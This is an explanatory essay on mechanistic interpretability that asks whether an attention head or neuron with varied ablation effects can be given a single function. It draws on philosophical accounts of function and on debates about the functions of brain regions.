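# Whether a model component can be identified with a single function when its effects vary

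## Components, effects and functions in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers break a network into parts, find out what each part contributes, and often name the part after the function they claim it has. Examples include "curve detectors" in vision models and "induction heads" in language models, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text.

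A component often changes the output in different ways on different inputs. It may help the model on one prompt and hinder it on another, or affect seemingly unrelated tasks. This makes it unclear whether its name describes a general job that covers all these cases, one of several jobs, or only what it did on the prompts tested.

A component is any part of a model that researchers can study and intervene on separately. Its effect on a given input is the change in the model's output when researchers remove or replace its activity. Experiments measure these effects, and researchers interpret them to assign the component a function, which is a description of what it does that explains some behaviour of the whole model.

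### The parts of a transformer

Most language models behind today's AI assistants are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called logits, and a final step turns them into probabilities.

Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At layer $\ell$ it equals the starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts of the layers so far have added:

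$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Every layer takes its input from the residual stream ("reads") and adds its output back ("writes"), so all communication between layers passes through the stream. The stream itself does no processing. Because the outputs add up, it makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. Within a head, the QK circuit determines how strongly the head attends to each position, and the OV circuit determines what it writes from the positions it attends to. The attention pattern is $A = \text{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x)$, where $x$ holds the vectors in the stream and the $W$s are learned weight matrices. The head transforms each vector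 by $W_O W_V$ and mixes the results across positions, weighted by $A$.

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the halves separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only model, recording every attention pattern, and then running the model again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits depend linearly on the tokens, and only the OV side is still active.

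It is easier to see where an attention head attends than what it passes on. Anyone can plot an attention pattern and look at it, as *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out, but the vector that the OV circuit carries is a dense list of numbers with no human labels.

The split between the QK and OV circuits also limits what a single head can do. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that attends back to "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. The QK circuit lets "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit then promotes "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit promotes both words whether "in" or "at" is attending, the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They frequently found such errors in one-layer models.

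The other main part of a layer is the MLP block, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrices are the activities of the block's neurons. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve facts.

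A feature is a property of the input, or a state of the model, that corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and it may coincide with a single neuron. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers say carry out a task together. A description in terms of features or circuits may be incomplete. For example, researchers have found a direction they can use to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also represent refusal in other places.

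### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers intervene on a component to establish its effect, because observing it is not enough. Ablation removes the component's contribution by setting its activity to zero or to an average. Activation patching replaces its activity on one input with its activity on another.

Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the model:

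1. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The capital city of France is", which the model continues with "Paris".
2. The corrupt run uses a prompt such as "The capital city of Italy is", which leads to "Rome". The researchers store the activity of every component.
3. The patched run repeats the clean prompt, but with one component's activity taken from the corrupt run.

If the model now favours "Paris" less, the component contributed to that preference. Researchers can also insert a component's clean activity into the corrupt run to see how far it restores "Paris". Removing the clean activity tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while restoring it tests whether the component is sufficient, at least to some degree.

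The measured effect of an ablation depends a good deal on the value that replaces the component's output. That output may never have been zero during training, so a zero ablation may do damage by giving later layers an unfamiliar input rather than by removing the component's information. An average is usually safer, but it can also be unfamiliar. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie around the edge of a circle, whose average is the centre, where no real activation falls. Using the component's activation from another prompt of the same kind avoids this problem.

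The choice of what to measure also matters. Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference, which here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". It doesn't change when a component raises both scores equally. The probability of the right answer is a riskier measure because it can miss components that lower the right answer's score, which is a serious defect when studying components whose effects change sign.

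### The effect on one prompt and the average effect

Barez and colleagues write the effect of a component $S$ on an input $x$ as

$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $M$ is the performance measure, and $\tilde{h}_S$ is the activity that replaces the activity of $S$. The effect is the performance on the normal run minus the performance with the replacement. It is positive when the component's normal activity improves performance and negative when it worsens it. Later layers run as usual on the altered stream, so the effect includes any resulting changes in their activity.

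The average effect on a behaviour $B$ is the mean of $s(S,x)$ over a set of prompts that represent that behaviour. This average can give a very different impression from the individual values of $s(S,x)$. The following invented numbers show a head's effects on four prompts, measured by the logit difference.

| Prompt | Normal run | Head's activity replaced | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
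| 2 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Researchers can measure the head's effects correctly and still reach different conclusions about it, depending on which prompts they test. One who tests only prompts 1 and 2 will call the head helpful, while one who tests only prompts 3 and 4 will call it harmful. One who tests all four and reports the average effect will conclude that the head does nothing, although it changed the result by two points every time.

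Some standard scores also miss effects that cancel out in the average. The necessity score of Barez and colleagues is the fraction of average performance lost when researchers replace the component's activity. For the invented head, it is $1 - 4/4 = 0$. Their coverage score is the share of prompts on which the size of the effect, whether positive or negative, passes a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, the same head scores 100%.

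Studies that look for the circuit behind a whole task average effects across prompts to reduce noise from particular examples. This works when the differences between prompts are noise, but if they follow a pattern, averaging removes the evidence of that pattern. More recent work also looks for circuits on individual prompts, because the relevant computation can differ substantially from one prompt to another.

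### Three ways in which effects vary

"The head behaves differently on different inputs" can mean several things, and each calls for a different test.

A component may respond to different kinds of input. A neuron may become active for several kinds of image, or an attention head may attend to names in one text and punctuation in another. Researchers can see this by recording the component's activity, without intervening on the model.

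A component's effect may vary in size or sign. Barez and colleagues propose a consistency score for rewordings of the same prompt, equal to the square of the average effect divided by the average of the squared effects. A hypothetical component with effects of +3 and +1 on two rewordings would score 4/5, or 0.8, while one with effects of +2 and −2 would score 0. A change of sign therefore lowers the score far more than a moderate change of size.

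A component may also serve different tasks. To test this, researchers compare its effect on a target behaviour with its effects on other behaviours. The specificity score of Barez and colleagues divides the size of the average effect on the target by the sum of the sizes of the average effects on all the behaviours, including the target. An average effect of 3 on the target and 1 on a single other task gives 0.75. If the other task instead consisted of the four prompts in the table, the average effect on it would be zero and the score would be a perfect 1, even though the head altered every result.

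These kinds of variation can occur separately. The head that attends to "keep" pushes the model towards "bay", which helps prediction after "at" and hurts it after "in", so its effect on performance changes sign while its operation stays the same. Similarly, a head that copies names from earlier in the text could serve many tasks while only copying. Whether a constant operation is enough to give a component a single function is disputed, and measuring effects cannot settle the question alone.

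### How components map to functions

In a one-to-one mapping, each component has one function and each function belongs to one component. This is the simplest case for someone interpreting the model, who could then list each component with its function. In a one-to-many mapping, one component has several functions or serves several capabilities. In a many-to-one mapping, several components share one function. A network can combine the last two, with each component having several functions and each function spread over several components.

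In the many-to-one case, removing one of two heads that do the same job may change little, because the other still does it. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component lacks a function. Elhage and colleagues note a related problem in reading a model's weights: a head may have a weight of zero for some token only because another head already attends to that token and plays the same role. Barez and colleagues cite such redundant pathways as one reason strict proofs of necessity and sufficiency are hard to obtain.

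There is good evidence that some components have a single function. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that respond to curves at particular angles. They drew on seven kinds of evidence. When they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. They also built a curve detector by setting weights by hand, and it closely matched the original's behavior. They still could not fully rule out that the neurons also respond to something else in rare cases.

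### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons were the first components to show the problem clearly. Early interpretability research often took the single neuron as its unit of analysis, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from 2015 onwards of artificial neurons that respond to several kinds of thing. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these share some subtle property and concluded that they do not, because images optimised to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

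Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it does or represents several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic component does or represents only one. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition for neurons: a polysemantic neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and intervening on this activity must change the behaviour associated with both. A neuron that responds to cars and another concept therefore doesn't qualify if its response to cars has no effect on the model's behaviour.

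A neuron that responds to different things is polysemantic only if those things are unrelated, which is easy to judge for cats and cars. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either left or right. The network detects the two orientations through separate pathways and then joins them. Olah and colleagues count these neurons as genuine dog-head detectors because the two cases are related.

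Polysemanticity makes circuits much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that we can't examine separately.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features must share dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Olah and colleagues saw what looked like superposition in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to wheels below and windows above. The next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs one fewer neuron.

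Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which polysemanticity arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are polysemantic too, and they doubt that neurons, heads or layers are the natural units of a network.

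## The dilemma about components with varied effects

The claim that a certain attention head copies names helps explain how a model ends a story with the right character's name. The explanation is less clear if removing that head also changes how the model writes code or continues a list.

The argument below makes the problem precise. It is a reconstruction, assembled from claims that interpretability researchers and philosophers make separately.

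1. Researchers explain a behaviour by pointing to a component and saying what function it performs.
2. Intervening on the component changes other behaviours too.
3. Either all of the component's effects share a property, or they do not.
4. If they do, researchers can describe the function as producing that property. The description may have to be so general that it says little about the behaviour they wanted to explain.
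5. If they do not, naming the component does not tell anyone which effect will occur. The context has to settle that, so the context does the explaining.
6. In both cases, the component's function explains less than it seemed to.

Philosophers of neuroscience face the same choice about brain regions. Invariantists hold that a region's function stays the same in every context, while contextualists hold that it changes with context.

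### A function within one behaviour

A component can help explain one behaviour without having only one function. A mechanism, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), explains a capacity or behaviour of a whole through the organisation and activities of its parts. It is therefore always a mechanism for a particular capacity or behaviour. The search for a mechanism typically begins with a phenomenon that needs explaining (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025). A part's function is then the role it plays in that mechanism (Rabiza, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, 2026).

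By this standard, the tongue has one function in speech and another in swallowing. An explanation of how people pronounce "t" doesn't need to mention swallowing. Similarly, an explanation of how a model copies a name can cite an attention head regardless of what else that head does.

It does not follow that the head is a "name-copying head" in general. This matters for the larger goal, described in the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, of explaining what each neuron or head does and then combining these explanations into an account of the whole model. If each description holds for only one behaviour, researchers need a new description for every behaviour, and a list of heads with one label each will not explain the whole model.

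Christopher Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, ran into this problem when he studied how language models do arithmetic. When he looked only at arithmetic expressions, he began to find a partial explanation. On the full training distribution, however, all the components he had thought were involved were doing other things, often as their main activity. He called the investigation very casual, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But the Transformer Circuits Thread also notes that attention heads can look quite different on broad text than on specific datasets.

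Finding a component that causally affects a behaviour is also only part of finding its function. Barez and colleagues call this search localisation, and consider it a useful starting point but not a self-contained analysis. For Rabiza, localisation requires breaking the task into simpler operations and finding evidence that something in the system performs each one. If ablating a component makes the model worse at arithmetic, that does not show whether the component adds, carries digits or recognises that the text contains a sum.

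### Which effects count as functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise. Removing it would stop both, but people normally consider only the pumping a function. Resolving the dilemma therefore requires some way to separate functions from other effects.

On the causal-role account in Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), a part of a system has the function of doing X if it can do X and this helps explain how the system does Y. For example, the heart's function in circulation is to pump blood, not to make noise, because only the pumping helps explain how blood circulates. The function is relative to the capacity Y, so the same part can have another function when researchers analyse a different capacity. Ernest Nagel's earlier account also made functions relative, but to a goal state of the larger system, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional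 Explanation*.

On the selected-effect account, by contrast, a part's function is whatever it did in the past that led to its being there now. Millikan, who defined such "proper functions" in a 1984 book, writes that both they and "Cummins functions" seem useful in biology. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) gives the example of activity in a frog's brain. If this activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, then carrying that information is its function in frogs today. Philosophers who apply the account to AI substitute training for natural selection.

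The two accounts can assign different functions to the head that attends to "keep" and promotes both "mind" and "bay". Training presumably strengthened its promotion of "bay" because this helps after "at". Promoting "bay" after "in" is a by-product, so on the selected-effect account it is not part of the head's function. On the causal-role account, whether it is part of the function depends on what researchers want to explain. If they are analysing why the model tends to write "keep … in bay", it is, because they need to cite it in their explanation. Olah similarly observes that an impartial account of the mechanism includes all of these patterns, and that some are "correct" and others "bugs" only relative to the training distribution or to some task.

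The causal-role account easily allows a component to have many functions, because there are many capacities to analyse. It also has no place for malfunction, because a part that stops making its usual contribution is playing a different role. The selected-effect account does allow malfunction, but it requires researchers to find out what training selected the component for.

It is hard to establish what training selected a single head to do. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the behaviour of model components back to the training examples that shaped them, found that the most influential examples for one induction head also mattered across the wider induction mechanism. Training may therefore have selected for the mechanism as a whole more than for anything particular to that head. A training example can also affect a head indirectly by changing the components that feed into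 it, and the method cannot always separate this effect from the example's direct influence on the head.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes a third account, in which a component has a "deployment function" if it contributes to the purpose for which people design, deploy or use the system, even if they don't know the component exists. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive seawater, and its minerals served that purpose by forming fracture-resistant structures that the builders didn't know about. This account also allows for malfunction, and it suits researchers who care about what a model does now. However, it would let a head gain or lose a function when a company puts the same model to a new use.

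These accounts may be partly compatible. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that functional analysis mainly aims to explain a system's present capacities, not why its parts are there. But it suggests that a historical constraint could resolve some problems with functional explanations.

How often the dilemma arises depends on the account of function. If history determines function, a component with ten effects might have one function and nine by-products, which a description of its function need not cover. If causal role determines function, every effect that contributes to a capacity under study counts. Most interpretability research is closer to the causal-role account in practice, since researchers choose a behaviour and look for the components that contribute to it. Their usual method therefore has to deal with the dilemma.

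### Descriptions that are too general

Any set of effects shares some property, so one can always state a single function if nothing limits the description. For example, one could say that a component "lowers the loss", which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Training adjusts every component to reduce the loss, so this description is probably true on average of nearly all of them, and it is too general to explain why this head matters for names. "Raises names in stories and lowers repeated items in lists" is too specific, because it only joins the observed effects with "and".

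In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give grounds for rejecting both. They connect understanding with compression. On their view, a good explanation is shorter than the observations, and someone could use it to reproduce them or predict new ones. They also require explanations to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would count against them. A list as long as the data does not compress it. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

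A description of a function should therefore predict a component's effects on new inputs and rule some effects out. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) turns the demand for prediction into a score, which it calls lift:

$$P(e) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_e(z), y(z))\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_0(z), y(z))\big]$$

Here $e$ is the description, $z$ is an input not used to write it, and $y(z)$ is what the component did on that input. A judge uses the description to make the prediction $p_e(z)$, while $p_0(z)$ is an uninformed guess. The scoring rule $s$ scores better predictions higher, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over inputs. Lift is positive only if the description improves on guessing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* applies the score to predictions of when a unit is active, but researchers could apply the same formula to predictions of the unit's effects.

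Whether the description "lowers the loss" helps a judge depends on what the judge has to predict. The description rules out harmful effects, so it might improve predictions of whether a head will help or hurt, but it doesn't improve predictions of which word the head will promote.

A general description can still be precise. "Doubles the number" applies to every number and gives an exact answer for each. Similarly, "copies the token it attends to" could apply across stories, code and translation, and anyone who can see the attention pattern could use that description to predict which token the head will promote. The fourth step of the argument is therefore right about vague descriptions, but it is mistaken if it treats all general descriptions as vague.

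New inputs also need to differ from the old ones in ways that could expose a mistake. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that help to settle the meaning of ambiguous words in two models, one with 14 million parameters and one with 410 million. When the researchers changed a word's position or part of speech, the heads in the larger model kept their behaviour much better. This supports a broader description of how those heads behave. We don't know whether their effects are equally robust, because the researchers tested what the heads contribute to disambiguation only on the original sentences.

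### When the context decides

A thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. These effects are opposites, but "keeps the room at 20 degrees" describes both, and anyone who knows the temperature can predict which will happen. A penknife can cut string or open a bottle, but no description of the knife alone would let you predict which someone will use it for.

The fifth step of the argument is strongest for components that resemble the penknife. Context matters for both the penknife and the thermostat, as it does for every component of a neural network, because components respond to their inputs. But a single description can cover how the thermostat's effect depends on context. A component like the thermostat can have effects that change sign from one prompt to the next without having a second function.

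Even for a component like the penknife, context explains only part of an effect. The penknife could not have cut the string without its blade. A component's ability to produce an effect is therefore also part of the explanation, but predicting the effect requires knowing what determines which ability is used.

Whether a component's effects seem to share a property can also depend on the level of description. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites the example of a "name-mover" head, which copies a name to the place where the model has to produce it. The head can carry entirely different internal signals in prompts built on different templates, yet keep the same high-level role. A researcher will therefore find several cases when describing the signals but only one when describing the role.

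Williams and colleagues argue that neither level should be singled out as the mechanism. Biologists study molecules, cells and whole organs, and treat each as made of mechanisms at the level below. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network must have one true decomposition. They hold that the most useful decomposition depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, detect deception or understand how the model generalises. Someone trying to block a specific signal may need the detailed description even if the component's general role is constant.

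This freedom means that researchers who find an effect that doesn't fit a component's proposed function can always describe the function more generally, so that it covers that effect too. Doing so is worthwhile only if the more general description still predicts something.

### One function badly described, or several functions

When a component does something unexpected, it may have been misnamed rather than have a second function. In a forum comment about induction heads, Olah imagines a researcher who calls a neuron a "golden retriever detector" and later learns that it detects U-shaped floppy ears, which several kinds of dog have. The neuron had one function all along, and the researcher was wrong about what it was.

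The two possibilities predict different responses to some pictures. If the neuron detects floppy ears, it should respond to a spaniel but not to a golden retriever whose ears are hidden. If it still responds to the retriever, then detecting floppy ears can't fully explain its responses, and the neuron may have two functions or a third description may fit better. More pictures of ordinary golden retrievers wouldn't distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict the same response.

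Researchers can always defend the claim that a component has a single function by revising the description again, so this defence needs the same limits as any other description. "Floppy ears" is a good revision because it explains the original cases and makes predictions about new ones that could easily be wrong. "Floppy ears or car bonnets" would only add the latest unexpected case to the description.

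Olah thinks it is hard to tell a monosemantic component from a slightly polysemantic one with a strong main feature, and he argues that "mostly monosemantic" is enough for many purposes. If a component's other activities are weak, they will interfere only mildly with an explanation of its main one. He contrasts this with a supposed "divisible by seven" detector that mostly does other things, and does them more strongly and on a broader range of text. Its name would mislead researchers even if it did detect multiples of seven. The size and frequency of the other effects therefore matter, as well as their number.

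### Five criteria for monosemanticity

Disagreement over whether a component does one thing often comes from different standards for "one thing". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, separates five criteria that researchers use:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language captures its behaviour.
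- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Researchers cannot split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet some criteria for having a single function and fail others. Imagine a pair of neurons in an image-recognition network that researchers treat as one unit. Both neurons respond only to floppy ears, so the pair fires on a coherent set of inputs, detects a concept reliably and has a two-word description. But the network uses one neuron to identify the breed and the other to determine which way the head is facing, so the pair has two causal roles and researchers can split it into two units.

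*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two conditions make a unit monosemantic. It must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria provide inconclusive evidence or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. The pair of neurons fails the first condition. Whether it fails the second depends on the level of detail. Splitting the pair helps to explain how the network detects the direction of the head, but it might add nothing to a rough account of how the network recognises dogs.

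Most simple measures depend only on how a component responds to its inputs. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's response to its strongest feature by the sum of its positive responses to all features. A neuron with a response of 9 to one feature and 1 to another would score 0.9, well below the study's usual threshold of 0.999 for a monosemantic neuron. The measure works in a small artificial model where researchers know all the features, but a perfect score does not show how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

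Experiments also suggest that one criterion can be met without another. Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza, in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained an image model with an extra penalty that encourages spatial organisation. They found that this concentrated the causal circuits but did not make individual neurons more monosemantic. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that even a structurally well-defined unit may not match any human category. It reports a correlation of 0.71 between the stability of units and their monosemanticity, across 40 combinations of datasets, models and feature-extraction methods, so stability is good evidence of a consistent meaning but does not guarantee it.

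### A worked example

A description can cover many effects without predicting them. In an invented example, researchers write several descriptions of an attention head from one batch of prompts, then test them on 100 new prompts. For each new prompt, they find the token whose score the head changes most, and record whether the head raises or lowers that score and whether the token occurred earlier in the prompt. There are four possible results, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

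- In 40 stories, the head raises a name that occurred earlier.
- In 30 pieces of code, it raises a variable that occurred earlier.
- In 20 lists, it lowers an item that occurred earlier.
- In 10 sums, it raises a new digit.

A judge who has not seen these results predicts each one from the prompt and a description. When the description leaves more than one result open, the judge picks one of them at random, with equal probability. A description's coverage is the share of effects it is true of, and its lift is the share of the judge's predictions that are correct, minus 25%.

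| Description of the head | Coverage | Right predictions | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes some token's score | 100% | 25% | 0 |
| Changes an earlier token's score | 90% | 45% | 20 |
| Raises an earlier token's score | 70% | 70% | 45 |
| Raises an earlier name in stories | 40% | 55% | 30 |
| A separate rule for each of the four kinds of text | 100% | 100% | 75 |

"Changes some token's score" is true of every effect, but a judge using it does no better than guessing. "Changes an earlier token's score" is true of 90 effects, but the judge still has to guess whether the score goes up or down and gets only 45 right. The description limited to stories covers 40 effects, and the judge has to guess on the other 60 prompts, getting another 15 right.

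The separate rules are right on all 100 prompts, but only if the judge knows what kind of text each prompt is. Without that information, the judge does best by predicting a raised earlier token every time, which is right on 70 prompts, so the other 30 correct predictions depend on knowing the kind of text.

The researchers may be able to avoid this choice. Suppose they find that earlier layers already favour the repeated item in the lists and nowhere else. They can then describe the head as lowering an earlier token if earlier layers already favour it, and raising it otherwise. For a judge who can see what the earlier layers favour, this single description covers 90% of the effects and predicts all of those correctly, a lift of 65 points.

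The single description's lift is lower than that of the separate rules, but it also applies to kinds of text that the rules do not mention. On 20 poems, a judge using the separate rules would have to guess and would be right about 5 times. If the single description gave 17 right answers, that would be good evidence for one function whose effects depend on the input. If it also gave about 5, the researchers would have little reason to prefer it to a list of several functions. Neither result would explain the new digits in the 10 sums. Producing those digits could be a second function if training selected the head for doing so, or if the digits help explain how the model does arithmetic. Otherwise, they would be a by-product.

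## Answers worked out for brain regions

Neuroscientists ran into this problem some two decades ago, once they had enough brain scans to compare. In a typical experiment, researchers contrast two tasks and look for regions more active in one of them. In *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, Klein gives the example of a region in the left fusiform gyrus that is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards. On this basis, Cohen and colleagues concluded in 2000 that the region identifies the visual forms of words. But it also becomes more active when people name pictures or patches of colour, or read braille.

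This makes it risky to infer a mental process from activity in a region, a step that Poldrack called reverse inference in 2006. How far activity in region $R$ supports the claim that process $F$ is under way depends on how often $R$ is active without $F$:

$$p(F \mid R) = \frac{p(R \mid F)\,p(F)}{p(R \mid F)\,p(F) + p(R \mid \text{not } F)\,p(\text{not } F)}$$

Suppose that 20% of tasks involve identifying words, and that the region is active in 90% of those. If it is active in only 5% of other tasks, seeing it active raises the probability of word identification from 20% to 82%. If it is active in 60% of other tasks, the probability rises only to 27%.

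Klein thinks the name "reverse inference" is unfortunate because it suggests that only the step from activity to process is flawed. If a region called a word-form area does many things, it is just as unclear what justified that name.

The fusiform region is not unusual. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, cites a review in which the average area of the cortex took part in at least nine types of task. Rathkopf (2013), in *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, reports that by 1984 one specialist could list 20 theories of the function of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory.

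### One more abstract function

Price and Friston proposed in 2005 that brain regions seem to do many things only because the available labels are too specific. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, their paper largely established the current use of the term "cognitive ontology", which is the set of mental states and processes that a theory assumes to exist. Price and Friston wanted a new ontology in which each region has a single function that covers every case of its activity. For the fusiform region they suggested "sensorimotor integration", which means combining information from perception and movement. With a full set of such labels, researchers could predict the function from the region and vice versa.

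Klein illustrates the appeal of this idea with the fast Fourier transform, a piece of software that converts a signal into the frequencies that make it up. An image program uses it to find fine detail that can be dropped to save space, and an audio program uses it to separate channels, but it performs the same conversion in both.

He doubts that "sensorimotor integration" is equally helpful. At some level of abstraction nearly all of the cortex integrates perception and movement, so the label can't explain why reading engages this region and not another. It is also hard to think of a theory of reading that the label would rule out.

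Price and Friston could answer that the label is a placeholder until someone finds a more precise one. Klein replies that there may be no more precise one, and gives the example of pistons in some diesel trucks. Usually a piston compresses fuel and air until they ignite, then passes on the power to drive the truck. When the driver switches on the engine brake, the wheels drive the piston instead, and it slows the truck by compressing air. The most general description he can find for both cases is that the piston speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps it steady, which is true of everything under the hood.

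A general description can be uninformative, as with the piston, or informative, as with the Fourier transform. Price and Friston's proposal therefore has to be judged separately for each brain region.

### One operation with many uses

"Compresses whatever gas is in its cylinder" is a better general description of the piston than the one Klein considers. It is true of the piston in both cases and not true of the radiator. It describes what the piston does, but not how that benefits the truck.

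Bergeron distinguishes between a brain region's working and its uses. The working is the operation the region carries out, and the uses are what the rest of the brain achieves with that operation. A region could then have one working and many uses.

Rathkopf gives a reason to look for functions that don't depend on the task. He argues that theories of the hippocampus multiply because each comes from one type of experiment. The theory that the hippocampus maps space came from tests in which animals must remember where a platform is hidden under cloudy water, and a theory about inference came from tests in which they learn associations involving odours. Rathkopf calls such functions "task-bound" and argues that they cannot explain why a region has the structure it has. The hippocampus has an intricate layered structure, unique in the mammalian brain and little changed across species, which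 suggests that it is built to do something in particular. He compares it to an antique olive pitter, whose ring, lever and x-shaped blade look pointless until someone explains what the device is for.

Burnston objects to this approach in a short article for iCog. His main evidence comes from area MT, a part of the visual cortex that textbooks describe as representing motion. Modellers have several good computational descriptions of parts of what MT does, but none covers all of it. They could use a more general description, but the most general ones in neuroscience apply to virtually every area, so they don't distinguish MT from its neighbours.

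This objection is strong for MT, but it depends on what modellers have found there. Another region could still have a single operation that is both constant and distinctive.

### Functions that change with context

Klein is a contextualist and sees no reason to give up specific functions just because a general one is also available. On his account, a reverse inference is valid if researchers stay within one context. If the region identifies words whenever people read, and a new task is a form of reading, activity in the region during that task is a sign that it is identifying words.

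It is hard to tell which tasks share a context. For Klein, a region's context is, strictly speaking, the network of regions it is working with, and the task is only a stand-in for that network. Researchers who group tasks differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same scans. For example, one area responds more to faces than to houses. Kanwisher and colleagues took this as evidence of a specialised system for faces. Ishai and colleagues treated recognising faces and recognising houses as two forms of a single process, so they took the difference as evidence about how that process works.

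Such groupings can be tested against brain data. In 2010, Lenartowicz and colleagues collected published scans for four supposed parts of "cognitive control": response selection, response inhibition, working memory and task switching. They checked how well a classifier could tell the patterns of activity apart. Most were fairly distinct, but task switching was much harder to tell from the others, so it may not be a separate process.

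Burnston argues for contextualism using area MT. Its cells respond to depth as well as motion, and their responses predict how animals judge depth. The two kinds of response are statistically independent. Because 94% of the cells respond to both, we can't save the rule of one function per part by dividing MT into a motion part and a depth part, a strategy that McCaffrey calls "subdivide-and-conquer".

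Burnston therefore describes MT with a list of functions, each tied to the contexts in which MT performs it. He calls the list open because researchers may add to it when they study new contexts. The list can still distinguish MT from other areas. Area V4 also represents depth, for instance, but it picks up bulges that curve towards the viewer, which MT cannot represent. McCaffrey, more of a pluralist, holds that different areas may suit different kinds of analysis.

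The most damaging complaint against contextualism is that it makes functions too easy to assign. Mace (2025) writes in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* that contextualism has no satisfying account of how researchers assign functions "other than by stipulation". If researchers can respond to every surprising result by declaring a new context with a new function, no result can count against the functions they assign.

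In an article for iCog, Burnston argues that researchers studying a brain area in a new context should start by assuming it performs one of its known functions. They should add a function only if the area does something there that none of the known functions can account for. This rule limits how fast an area's list of functions grows, but it doesn't define where one context ends and another begins. To draw that boundary, contextualists need independent tests like those Lenartowicz and colleagues ran.

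### Atomism and decomposition

Some philosophers draw a more radical conclusion from the same findings. They argue that if what a region does depends on everything around it, researchers cannot explain the brain by dividing it into parts with functions. Burnston calls this view holism and thinks it confuses two ideas.

Decomposition means working out how the parts of a system contribute differently to what it does. Atomism is stricter. It holds that a part's function must be specified with little reference to the rest of the system, and that the functions of the parts must then explain the whole, never the reverse. An atomist can accept that a muscle fibre needs both a nerve signal and a hand to move, but not that changes elsewhere alter the fibre's function.

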